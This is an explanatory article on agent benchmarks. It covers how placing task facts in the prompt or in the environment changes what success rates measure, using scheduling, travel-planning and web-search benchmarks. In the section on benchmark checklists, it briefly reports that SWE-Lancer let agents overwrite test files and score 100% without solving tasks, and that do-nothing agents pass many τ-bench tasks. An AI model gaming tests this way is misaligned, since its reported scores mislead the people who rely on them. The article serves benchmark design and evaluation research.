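# Prompt-driven and environment-driven agent benchmarks: how the place of task information changes what a score measures

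## Where the information for a task can be placed

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how well an AI agent works. An agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a calendar search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and then makes its next call. Each task depends on particular facts, such as whether someone is busy at ten, which file contains a bug, or what fee a bank charges. The task's writer has to decide where to put those facts.

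In a *prompt-driven* benchmark, the instruction contains every fact the agent needs for the task. The instruction is everything in the model's input before it acts, including the system prompt and any pasted documents. In an *environment-driven* benchmark, the agent must obtain at least one needed fact by acting, usually by reading its environment. The environment is anything the agent can see or change only through its own steps, such as files, databases, web pages or games. Both kinds of benchmark are scored by success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but the two rates measure different things.

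### One meeting, two tests

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a planning benchmark from Google DeepMind, includes a thousand scheduling problems. In one, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00, as early as possible. Gerald is busy from 10:30 to 11:00, from 12:00 to 14:00 and from 14:30 to 15:00. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30, from 10:00 to 11:00 and from 12:30 to 16:00. The prompt contains all of this. The answer is 9:30, and a program checks the model's proposal against it.

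The calendars can also be left out of the prompt and placed behind a search tool, as in WorkBench, a test of office work that Styles and Miller re-ran in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026). Its calendar holds 300 events and is one of five databases that the agent can reach through 26 tools. The agent receives a short request and has up to 20 steps. A program then compares the final state of the databases with the correct one.

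In the pasted version, the score depends on whether the model reads six busy blocks correctly, works out the gaps, picks the earliest shared one and writes it in a form the checking program can parse. The tool version requires the same arithmetic, but the agent must also pick the right tool, write a query that covers both people and the right day, notice if the results are incomplete, stop searching in time and create the event with the right details.

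Incomplete search results can mislead an agent. Many of WorkBench's search tools return at most five results per query, and Gerald and Melissa have six busy blocks between them. Suppose an agent makes one query, gets five blocks and assumes it has seen everything. If the missing block is Melissa's 9:00 meeting, the agent books 9:00 and fails, but if it is her long afternoon one, the agent books 9:30 and passes despite making the same mistake. Styles and Miller found models making this mistake in their 2026 runs.

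Scores also depend on the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, manages its input and runs the steps. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent benchmarks through one shared harness and compared the results with the originally reported scores. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because a structured tool interface removed parsing failures. On the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, the originally reported scores were 61.2% for GPT-4o and 20.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Under the shared harness, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7%. They conclude that a score reflects the whole configuration of model, harness and environment. A prompt-driven test also needs some software around the model, but a correct answer depends on far less of it.

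Versions of GPT-4 scored 41% on the pasted-calendar problems and 43% on WorkBench in the first half of 2024. The scores are close by coincidence. The tasks and grading differ, so comparing them doesn't show how moving a calendar from the prompt to the environment affects performance. Measuring that effect requires keeping the task the same and changing only where the information is placed.

### Five places for a fact

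Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark in which agents must consult a user, give a compact notation for this. They write a task as

T = (I, S₀, E, K)

where I is the instruction, S₀ is the initial state of the environment, E is the evaluation function, and K is the set of facts that only the user holds and the agent must ask for. If K is empty they call the task autonomous: I and S₀ between them contain everything the agent needs.

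With the meeting as the example, a needed fact can lie in any of five places.

| Place | The meeting task | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt lists the six busy blocks | I |
| Environment | A searchable calendar holds the six busy blocks | S₀ |
| User | Gerald would give up his 10:30 slot, but only Gerald can tell the agent so | K |
| Model's weights | The model saw this problem and its answer in training | no symbol |
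| Grader only | The answer key demands the title "Weekly sync", which appears nowhere else | E alone |

A prompt-driven task has all its facts in I, and K is empty. S₀ may also be empty or hold nothing that matters. In an environment-driven task, some of the facts move from I into S₀ or K. The pasted calendar and the searchable one both count as autonomous in this notation; they differ in how the task writer divides the facts between I and S₀. Chen and colleagues mostly study moving facts into K. They turn a request to return "the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" into a request to return the shirt bought last week, make sure the order history contains several shirts, and leave the choice of shirt to a simulated user, a language model playing the customer.

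The model's weights have no symbol because the task writer does not control them. Some of the knowledge in them is harmless background, such as how long half an hour is. Contamination, where the model saw test questions or answers in training or can find them during the test, is more troublesome. WorkBench has been public since 2024 with no private portion, and Styles and Miller write that they have no clean way to tell real gains from memorisation. A fact in the weights can make an environment-driven task nearly prompt-driven without visibly changing the task.

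If a fact needed to pass a task appears only in the grader, the task is defective, because no agent can obtain that fact and passing depends on luck. WorkBench had several defects of this kind before its revision. One email task required a subject line that could not be derived from the task's wording. In 56 other tasks, the agent had to draw a chart up to the present, and the grader accepted charts that ended on the last day with data but rejected those that ended on the sandbox's current day, although both showed the same data. Styles and Miller re-scored GPT-4 on the old and corrected versions, and its score rose from 49% to 57%. Not all of the corrections concerned missing facts, but the model was the same in both runs, so the eight-point increase came from the changes to the test.

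The labels "prompt-driven" and "environment-driven" are descriptive, and no standard source seems to define them as a pair. Researchers use other terms, such as "full information", "curated materials" or "partial observability", for overlapping ideas. Many benchmarks mix the two approaches. WorkBench's requests leave out the calendar but include the exact text of some emails. When Styles and Miller revised the benchmark, they added the permitted values and result limits to the tool descriptions, so agents no longer had to discover them by trial. This moved facts from the environment to the instruction, though the benchmark remains environment-driven.

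### Splitting a success rate

Suppose someone can tell, for each attempt, whether the agent got hold of the facts it needed. Out of N attempts it found them in F and did not in the other N − F. It succeeded in a of the first group and b of the rest. The success rate is (a + b)/N, which equals (F/N)(a/F) + ((N − F)/N)(b/(N − F)). In the language of probability, with the bar meaning "given that":

P(success) = P(found) × P(success | found) + P(not found) × P(success | not found)

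Suppose two hypothetical agents each handle 100 meeting requests. Agent A finds all the busy blocks in 70 cases and books the right time in 63 of those. In the other 30, it gets 3 right by luck, so its success rate is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66. Agent B finds all the blocks in 95 cases, books the right time in 66 of them, and fails the remaining 5, so its success rate is also 0.66. Agent A searches badly and schedules well, and agent B does the reverse. If the prompt included the calendars and nothing else changed, agent A would score 90% and agent B about 69%.

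In a prompt-driven test, P(found) is 1 by design, so the score measures only P(success | found). Treating P(found) as 1 is a slight overestimate, since a model can overlook a fact in a long prompt. For an environment-driven test, researchers can estimate the unknown probabilities with two extra runs. In a *supplied-information condition*, which papers call "oracle", "gold" or "sole-planning", they put the facts that the agent would normally have to find into the instruction. In a *no-information baseline*, the facts are not available anywhere, which gives a rough estimate of how often an agent succeeds without them.

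Real counts exist for a related comparison. Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records and ran three agents on eight tasks there. In one condition the agent could open everything that the relevant employee could see, which for some positions was 775 files. In the other it had only the files that an expert had picked for the task, nine in the median case. Both conditions are environment-driven, because the agent still had to open and read the files, but the expert's selection makes finding much easier. For each of 72 grading criteria in each run, Hua and Lian recorded whether the agent had read sufficient evidence and whether it passed. Leaving out the few cases where they could not tell, the counts are:

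| | All the employee's files | Expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Found, passed | 517 | 634 |
| Found, failed | 97 | 133 |
| Not found, passed | 53 | 18 |
| Not found, failed | 175 | 63 |

With all the files, the identity gives 0.729 × 0.842 + 0.271 × 0.232 = 0.677. With the expert's selection, it gives 0.904 × 0.827 + 0.096 × 0.222 = 0.769. The pass rates after finding are nearly equal (0.842 and 0.827), so the difference comes almost entirely from the rate of finding (0.729 and 0.904). Hua and Lian put the higher finding rate into the first calculation and got 78.4%, slightly more than the agents actually scored with the expert's files.

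This is about as clean as such a result gets, but it comes from eight tasks at one company, and the 95% interval for the difference in pass rates runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points. P(success | found) may also differ from the success rate the same agent would reach if it were always given the evidence, because the attempts in which it finds the evidence may be the easier ones. Hua and Lian call their figure descriptive for this reason. The same caution applies to the invented agents above, whose new scores assume that nothing else changes.

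In one of the eight tasks, the defence of a validation study, agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but after finding it they passed 92.9% of the time with all the files and 78.6% with the expert's selection. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that help a reader make sense of the evidence. Switching between two experts' selections for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, so the score also depends on which facts the expert chooses to supply. Narrowing the search helped some agents more than others. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with the selections.

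The identity treats finding as a yes-or-no event, but agents often find only part of the information. If an agent has found five of six busy blocks, whether that is enough depends on which block is missing. Hua and Lian therefore counted evidence as found only if the agent had read every source in at least one sufficient set. A looser rule would raise P(found) and probably lower P(success | found), while the overall success rate would stay the same.

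The identity also leaves out time. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) reports runs in which two simulated robots work together on physical tasks. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in control, the robots succeeded in 76.9% of tasks both when they saw only part of the scene and exchanged what they knew on meeting, and when they knew the position of every object from the start. Knowing the positions reduced the simulation steps from 3,041 to 1,742, so with a limit of 2,000 steps the success rates would probably have differed greatly. A step limit affects both halves of the identity, because an agent can run out of steps while searching or find everything with too few left to finish the task.

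### What the score is supposed to measure

Whether any of this is a flaw depends on what the test is for. Agent A's poor searching lowers its score even though it schedules well, which is a problem if the test is meant to measure scheduling. But searching is part of office work, so a test meant to predict how useful agent A would be in an office should count it.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure attributes they could not observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces it from a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl to the work of Samuel Messick, who treated validity as a property of an interpretation of the scores, not of the test itself. Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave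 out part of the ability (construct under-representation), or its scores can depend on something other than that ability (construct-irrelevant variance).

A benchmark that pastes the calendar into the prompt under-represents office work, because looking things up is part of that work. Making the agent search the calendar instead adds irrelevant variance to a test of scheduling, because scores then also depend on the five-result limit, the query syntax and the harness. A score from a pasted calendar can therefore be a valid measure of scheduling but a poor measure of office assistance.

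Benchmark designers could be much clearer about which of these they want. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. In 61.2%, the ability under test was a composite of several others. The paper recommends measuring such components separately and running baselines on any side skill that a task requires but does not aim to test. A condition that gives the agent the information it needs follows this advice, with searching as the side skill.

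Some evidence suggests that a test's form can matter more than its stated subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. The study included only single-turn tasks, so the result does not cover agents directly. But where the task information is placed is a larger difference in form than multiple choice versus free response, so it probably matters at least as much.

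For agents, the most practical treatment is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025). It separates two conditions that a benchmark must meet for its scores to reflect ability. *Task validity* holds if an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* holds if a positive evaluation result indicates that the agent solved the task. In the meeting example, a grader that looks for any event at 9:30 and ignores the attendees violates outcome validity. The task lacks task validity if a good scheduler fails because the calendar server is down, or if an agent that cannot schedule passes by reading the answer in a leftover file.

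One of their examples concerns τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, and it beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The database contained every fact the tasks were meant to depend on, but the do-nothing agent didn't need them. In terms of the identity, P(success | not found) was far too high. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, fails on outcome validity because an incorrect repair can pass the tests used for grading. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

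Of the checklist's ten items on task validity, six deal with tools and the environment. They cover, for instance, whether services stay available, whether old data is cleared between tasks, and whether the agent can reach the answers. None of these problems arises when the calendar is pasted into the prompt. An environment adds ways for a score to come out too high or too low. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, let agents overwrite the test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on that part of the test by 28 points. The checklist also recommends an automatic solver that completes each task, which would expose many of the facts that appear only in the grader, provided that the solver does not read the answer key.

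Task validity also depends on which capability the designer has named. A task with a searchable calendar is not a valid test of "scheduling", because an agent that can schedule may still lose the point through a bad query. The same task may be valid if the named capability is "handling meeting requests in an office".

### Whether a test of agents must hide something

Some researchers hold that a test with every fact in the prompt is not a test of agents at all. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) name three necessary properties of an agentic benchmark. Later actions must depend on earlier observations, the agent must revise its strategy as evidence comes in, and critical information about the state must be hidden, so that the agent has to acquire it through queries or tools (*partial observability*).

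They also give a formal criterion. Let π be a policy that may interact with the environment and g a function that answers from the initial input x in a single pass. R measures success, and τ is the record of an interaction. A task is agentic if

(max_π E[R(τ)] − max_g E[R(g(x))]) / max_π E[R(τ)] > δ

where E[·] is an average over tasks and chance events, and δ is a threshold that depends on the task. The left side is the share of the best achievable result that an agent loses if it cannot interact. Suppose the best interactive scheduler succeeds 95% of the time. With the calendars hidden, a single-pass answer is a guess among sixteen half-hour slots, right about 6% of the time, and the ratio is about 0.93. With the calendars in the prompt, a single pass might reach 93%, and the ratio drops to about 0.02. Moving the calendars is enough to carry the task across almost any threshold.

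Kim and colleagues argue that tasks a model can solve by direct prompting measure linguistic knowledge, whereas coding assistants, financial analysts and robots have to explore and adapt under uncertainty. They were also concerned that much of the earlier evidence on when teams of agents outperform a single agent came from static, fully visible tasks, because conclusions from those tasks can fail elsewhere. Adding agents helped steadily on HumanEval, a set of short and fully specified programming problems, but on a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every arrangement of several agents did worse than one agent alone, by 39% to 70%.

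This requirement is a reasonable rule for using the word "agentic", but it does not show that hidden facts make a better test. The τ-bench airline tasks hid many facts, yet an agent that did nothing passed more than a third of them. Designers who supply every fact, as Zheng and colleagues did, want to test planning separately from tool use, and hiding the calendars would mix the two. The requirement also covers fewer tasks than the label "environment-driven". If a single lookup returns both calendars, the agent has to act to get a hidden fact, but the task hardly requires a strategy that the agent revises as it goes. Kim and colleagues accept only benchmarks whose runs take more than three steps.

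They concede that "agentic" is relative to current models. Arithmetic word problems could become agentic if the test provided a calculator, though current models don't need one, and models may one day repair software in a single pass. The label depends on the model's ability when a task is merely difficult, but better reasoning can't supply a missing fact. No model can deduce from the names Gerald and Melissa that Melissa is busy at nine on Monday, so it has to look that up, ask, guess, or have seen the answer before.

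## TravelPlanner: planning with facts supplied and with facts to be looked up

For *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. They tested agents on the same requests once with search tools and once with the travel data in the prompt.

The simplest requests give a departure city, a destination, dates and a budget for one person. Harder ones involve two to eight travellers and add preferences about cuisine, room type, house rules or transport. A three-day trip goes to one city. For longer trips, the request names only a state, and the agent must choose two or three cities in it.

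Six search tools cover cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They search nearly four million records, about 99% of which are flights. The agent saves selected results in a notebook and has 30 steps to produce a day-by-day plan. A script then checks the plan against the stated requirements and eight commonsense rules that aren't in the request, such as never eating at the same restaurant twice. A plan fails if it breaks any requirement or rule, and the *final pass rate* is the share of plans that pass. Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, taking about 12 minutes per plan, so every task has a solution.

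In *two-stage* mode, the agent searches for information, then writes the plan from its notes. In *sole-planning* mode, the prompt supplies the information by naming the destination cities and listing their restaurants, hotels and other options, so the agent needs no tools.

GPT-4-Turbo produced passing plans for 6 of the 1,000 test requests (0.6%) in two-stage mode and 44 (4.4%) in sole-planning mode. The other four models produced no passing plans in two-stage mode.

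### Where the plans failed

Xie and colleagues also reported the percentage of GPT-4-Turbo's plans that satisfied each rule on easy, medium and hard requests, shown below. Easy requests include no cuisine preferences.

| Check | Two-stage | Sole-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | 37 / 31 / 34 | 76 / 72 / 79 |
| Complete information | 53 / 53 / 58 | 95 / 96 / 96 |
| Reasonable city route | 45 / 46 / 55 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
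| Cuisine | – / 11 / 11 | – / 58 / 47 |
| Budget | 10 / 8 / 4 | 37 / 35 / 25 |
| No conflicting transport | 70 / 73 / 83 | 60 / 57 / 88 |
| Minimum nights stay | 47 / 46 / 51 | 37 / 29 / 30 |
| Every check | 1.1 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 8.0 / 2.7 / 2.2 |

A plan fails "Within sandbox" if it contains anything not in the database, such as an invented hotel. It fails "Complete information" if it leaves out something important, such as where to sleep. Pass rates on both checks rose by about 40 points when the facts were in the prompt, probably because agents planning from their own notes lacked facts and either made them up or left a gap.

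The search counts support this. For three-day trips, the agent's notebook held the results of 3.7 searches on average, while the reference plans needed 7. For seven-day trips, it held 9.3 of the 17 needed. Most of the shortfall was in transport. On seven-day trips, the agent recorded 0.8 of 4 flight searches and 1.2 of 4 distance searches, but 2.5 of 3 accommodation searches. These counts probably exaggerate the gap a little, because they miss any search whose result the agent never wrote down, and because a planner who has found a good flight may not need the driving distance.

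Agents sometimes failed to find facts for reasons that had little to do with planning skill. The flight data was from 2022, and some agents searched with the wrong dates, got no results and repeated the query until the run stopped.

The sole-planning agent did worse on the minimum-stay rule at every level of difficulty. Many places to stay require a minimum number of nights, and GPT-4-Turbo had those numbers in its prompt but often booked shorter stays. Xie and colleagues don't explain why it broke the rule less often when it had to search. The agent sometimes planned for different cities with different hotels in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference. A plan that leaves out a hotel or a flight may also have fewer chances to break a rule about one.

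The model did not always use the supplied facts correctly. More than a fifth of the sole-planning plans failed the sandbox check, in some cases because the model gave the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. About two-thirds or more of the plans went over budget. Failures like these would have kept the final pass rate low however well the model searched. Scores on τ-Knowledge, a test on bank rules covered in a later section, also stay low even when the prompt contains the right documents.

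### What else the prompt gave away

In sole-planning mode, Xie and colleagues gave the model part of the solution as well as the facts. They took the destination cities from the human-written plans, so the model no longer had to choose them on longer trips. This partly explains the near-perfect score for city routes in this mode.

The choice of cities also affects whether a plan can meet the budget. Xie and colleagues set each request's budget from the cost of the human plan, and the cities in the prompt came from the same plan. The sole-planning model therefore always had cities with at least one affordable plan. An agent in two-stage mode could choose two cities where nothing fitted the budget and then fail however carefully it planned. Three-day trips don't have this problem, so comparing the modes on those trips alone would be fairer, but the published results are broken down by difficulty,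 not trip length.

Xie and colleagues suggest that agents, like people, have a limited "cognitive capacity" and do worse when they search and plan at once. Missing information could also explain their results, since an agent that has looked up about half of what it needs will write a bad plan even if searching doesn't impair its ability to plan. To separate the two explanations, one could give the first agent's notes to a fresh copy of the model and see whether it writes a better plan than the first agent did.

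Both scores are also close to zero, which limits what their difference can show about searching. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is too large to be chance (the 95% interval is roughly 2.4 to 5.2, treating the runs as independent samples). But P(success | found), from the identity in the previous section, was only about 4%, so even perfect searching could have added only about four points to the two-stage score. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which passed 0% with tools and 0.6% when it planned directly from the supplied facts, the comparison shows almost nothing about searching.

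### The case for supplying everything

*NATURAL PLAN*, the source of the calendar problem in the previous section, tests only planning. Zheng and colleagues also wrote 1,000 problems about meeting friends around a city and 1,600 about planning trips. The prompts include driving times from Google Maps for the meetings and flight connections from Google Flights for the trips.

In one trip problem, a traveller has 14 days to spend seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, and wants to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Direct flights link only Reykjavik with London and London with Bucharest. The stays add up to 16 days, but a travel day counts for both cities, so the answer is Reykjavik on days 1–7, London on days 7–10 and Bucharest on days 10–14.

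Supplying the facts makes failures much easier to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model on the trip problems in 2024, solved 34.8% of them, and all five models fell below 5% on trips with ten cities. Missed searches can't explain that drop, because the prompt listed every flight connection. GPT-4o solved only 3.7% of the trip problems, and Zheng and colleagues could trace its failures to ignoring connections and dates given in the prompt. In TravelPlanner's two-stage mode, the same mistake could have come from a flight search the agent never made.

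The test is also easy to run, since nobody has to maintain a database or a set of tools. But according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash have already saturated it. Parts of it are still hard for smaller models. GPT-5-mini solved 88% of the calendar problems, but only 24% of the meeting problems and 2% of the trip problems.

### Gathering facts as part of planning

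Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), who present *ATLAS*, a system of cooperating agents from Google Cloud, argue that studies avoid the core challenge when they assume all the information is available upfront. In one of their examples, a traveller needs a private room in a place that accepts children under ten. The agent finds no such room in the cities it has chosen and has to search another, which it could not have known to do before its first plan failed.

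They tested this on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Letting the system revise each plan up to three times brought the final pass rate to 31.1%. Letting it search again when it judged that no valid plan was possible raised the rate to 44.4%. Each new search also led to new planning attempts, so the extra facts may not explain the whole gain, but further revisions without new searches had helped little.

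Which facts a planner needs can depend on the plan. Xie and colleagues could put the right cities in the prompt only because they already had a finished plan for each request. Supplying all the facts in the prompt works well when the needed facts are known in advance, as with flights between named cities, but much less well when the agent has to decide where to go.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a travel and shopping benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists "proactive information acquisition" as one of three abilities that a capable agent needs. Its travel tasks require a schedule accurate to the minute. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per task and got 35.0% of the plans entirely right, the best result of any model. In general, models that searched more scored higher.

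Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the most common type of error in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 was a failure to fit the parts of a plan together, such as scheduling activities that overlapped. The model also skipped searches, often for the travel time between two places. Much of the difficulty was in the planning even though the benchmark was built to include searching, which gives some support for testing planning separately.

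### Whether the gap persists

Scores in TravelPlanner's two-stage mode have risen a great deal. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured 21.2% for GPT-5 on the test set with tools, nearly five times GPT-4-Turbo's score with the facts supplied. Their harness added a calculator and left out the notebook, so the model was not the only change.

GPT-5 met every stated requirement in 71.1% of its plans but every commonsense rule in only 23.4%. After training on 180 of the benchmark's requests, a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 46.2% on the stated requirements and 69.0% on the commonsense rules, and passed 39.9% overall. The small model probably did better on the commonsense rules because it had learned this benchmark's particular rules, which the request leaves out in both modes, not because it has more common sense than GPT-5. Xie and colleagues note that people may define common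 sense differently.

Few researchers have published results for both modes. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the 180 validation requests, using older models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5. The paper compares several harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and EvoAgent generates a group of specialised agents. The paper's own harness, Behavior Forest, splits the trip into transport, meals, sights and lodging and then checks the shared budget.

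*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 150 trips in European cities, ran a cleaner comparison with newer models. For 30 tightly scheduled trips, it put the opening hours, entry slots, visit lengths and travel times into the system prompt and left all the choices to the models.

| Requests | System | Facts looked up | Facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, 180 | ReAct | 1.1% | 6.7% |
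| TravelPlanner, 180 | EvoAgent | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| TravelPlanner, 180 | Behavior Forest | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| WorldTravel, 30 | GPT-5.2 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| WorldTravel, 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| WorldTravel, 30 | GPT-5.1 | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| WorldTravel, 30 | DeepSeek v3.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| WorldTravel, 30 | Doubao 1.8 Pro | 13.3% | 3.3% |

In the TravelPlanner rows, the gap depends heavily on the harness, at 39 points for EvoAgent and under 3 for Behavior Forest. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the same requests with GPT-4o, using a harness that retrieves the data, plans and then checks the plan in separate stages.

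On the WorldTravel trips, the gap has almost disappeared. The five models together succeeded 27 times when they had to look up the facts and 26 times when the facts were supplied. Each trip is worth 3.3 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect, but it shows nothing like the sevenfold difference of 2024. These models found the facts well enough but failed to fit them into a schedule.

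That holds when the tools return text. When the tools returned screenshots of booking pages instead, GPT-5.2's score on all 150 trips fell from 32.7% to 19.3%. Wang and colleagues tested six other models both ways, and all of them also did worse with screenshots. So models now have little trouble finding the right page on this benchmark, but they still have trouble reading it from a screenshot.

GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of this kind for the stronger models released since. Newer travel benchmarks mostly test other things. In *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the traveller's needs change during the conversation. In *TREK* (2026), the best of 15 agents, running GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of requests. It met travellers' unstated needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but handled every other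 part of the job at least 86.7% of the time.

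## BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus: questions whose answers must be searched for

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in 2025. Agents search the live web for the answers, whereas agents in TravelPlanner search a database that researchers built for the test. Each question has one short answer, which usually takes many searches to find.

One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a fictional character who sometimes breaks the fourth wall, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, has a reputation for humour, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Checking that name against the clues takes minutes, but finding it from the clues is much harder, because there are many comic characters and no single clue rules out very many of them. The question writers created this asymmetry by starting with an answer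 and then writing clues for it. Grading is also easy, because a judge model only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing.

In the notation of the first section, I contains the clues, K is empty, and S₀ is the whole web, which the people running the test do not control.

The questions seem to need sustained searching. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ran them with different search settings for *BrowseComp*, a set of measurements from August 2026. When the software searched once, using the question as the query, and passed the results to Claude Opus 5, the model answered 11% or 12% correctly, depending on the search engine. With up to 25 turns of searching, it answered 82% to 89% correctly. The model also ran at a higher reasoning setting in the multi-turn runs, so searching may not explain the whole difference.

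The best systems now answer about nine questions in ten. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol when four copies work in parallel, and mentions 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5.

These scores come from different set-ups. Steel.dev lists Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, at 78.6% with one method of clearing old material from the model's input and 69.0% with another. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores vary even more. In the UniACE runs described earlier, Zhu and colleagues allowed it 20 steps and measured 12.9%. It used 19.7 steps on average, so it nearly always ran out. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, allowed 250 steps and measured 51.4%. The two harnesses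 differ in other ways, but an agent that has to stop after 20 steps will miss many answers.

### A fixed set of documents

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed set of 100,195 documents. OpenAI had published only questions and answers, so the team first had to work out which pages support each answer. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to find a page to support each clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the team could not download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and searched for replacements where the support was missing. Of these questions, 830 passed.

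A question has 6.1 *evidence documents* on average, including 2.9 *gold documents* that contain the answer. A gold document doesn't have to state the answer outright. If the question asks how many papers someone has published, a gold document can list the seven papers without giving the number.

The set also needed misleading documents, or searching it would be too easy. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler queries, and Chen and colleagues collected up to 100 Google results for each query. This produced *hard negatives*, pages that look relevant but don't support the answer, at about 76 per question. For the example above, a hard negative might describe another wisecracking superhero.

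BrowseComp-Plus includes a BrowseComp question only if o3 or a student could find its evidence and the pages could be downloaded. Its 830 questions are therefore not a random sample of the original 1,266, and are probably a little easier to research.

### With the evidence in the prompt

Because the evidence documents are labeled, Chen and colleagues could run a supplied-information condition, with all of a question's evidence documents in the prompt. They compared it with two kinds of search. Keyword search, using the standard method BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search, using the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns queries and documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.

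| Model | Keyword search | Embedding search | Evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |
| Difference in points | 11.1 | 25.1 | 10.2 |

GPT-4.1 correctly answered 121 of the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus when it used keyword search, and 776 when it was given the evidence documents. Annotators checked the other 54 and confirmed that the documents contained the information needed to answer them, so those failures were reasoning errors.

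Supplying the facts added far fewer points in TravelPlanner, where the planning itself was hard. Most of the work in a BrowseComp question is over once someone has collected the right six pages. (τ-Knowledge, the subject of the next section, also tries putting a whole library in the prompt.)

GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-32B is much smaller when both models are given the evidence than when they use embedding search, where it led by 25 points. Its lead in points is hardly different from its lead with keyword search, because both models scored so low there. The ratio between their scores, however, is much smaller than with either kind of search. GPT-4.1 answered about four times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-32B with keyword search, but only 1.12 times as many with the evidence supplied.

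Some of the remaining ten points have little to do with reasoning. For 50 questions, the documents were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. On the other 780, it answered about 89% correctly, roughly five points behind GPT-4.1.

Qwen3-32B probably scored low with search largely because it rarely searched. Although the prompt told it to use the search tool, it averaged 0.9 searches per question, compared with nine or ten for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B scored much higher when it searched more. Its score rose from 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting, where it made about two embedding searches per question, to 34.6% at its highest, where it made 24.

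### How often GPT-4.1 found the evidence

The identity from the first section gives an estimate of how often GPT-4.1 found what it needed. Assume that it never succeeds without the evidence, and that it uses evidence it has found as well as evidence in its prompt. Then P(found) is the score with search divided by the score with the evidence supplied:

keyword search: 0.1458 / 0.9349 = 0.156

embedding search: 0.3542 / 0.9349 = 0.379

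Chen and colleagues also measured *recall*, the average share of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned. GPT-4.1's recall was 16.4% with keyword search and 36.9% with embedding search. The match is closer than one should expect, because recall is based on the share of documents found, not the share of questions that the identity uses. An agent that finds a third of the documents for every question has the same recall as one that finds all the documents for a third of the questions and none for the rest, but their scores could differ widely.

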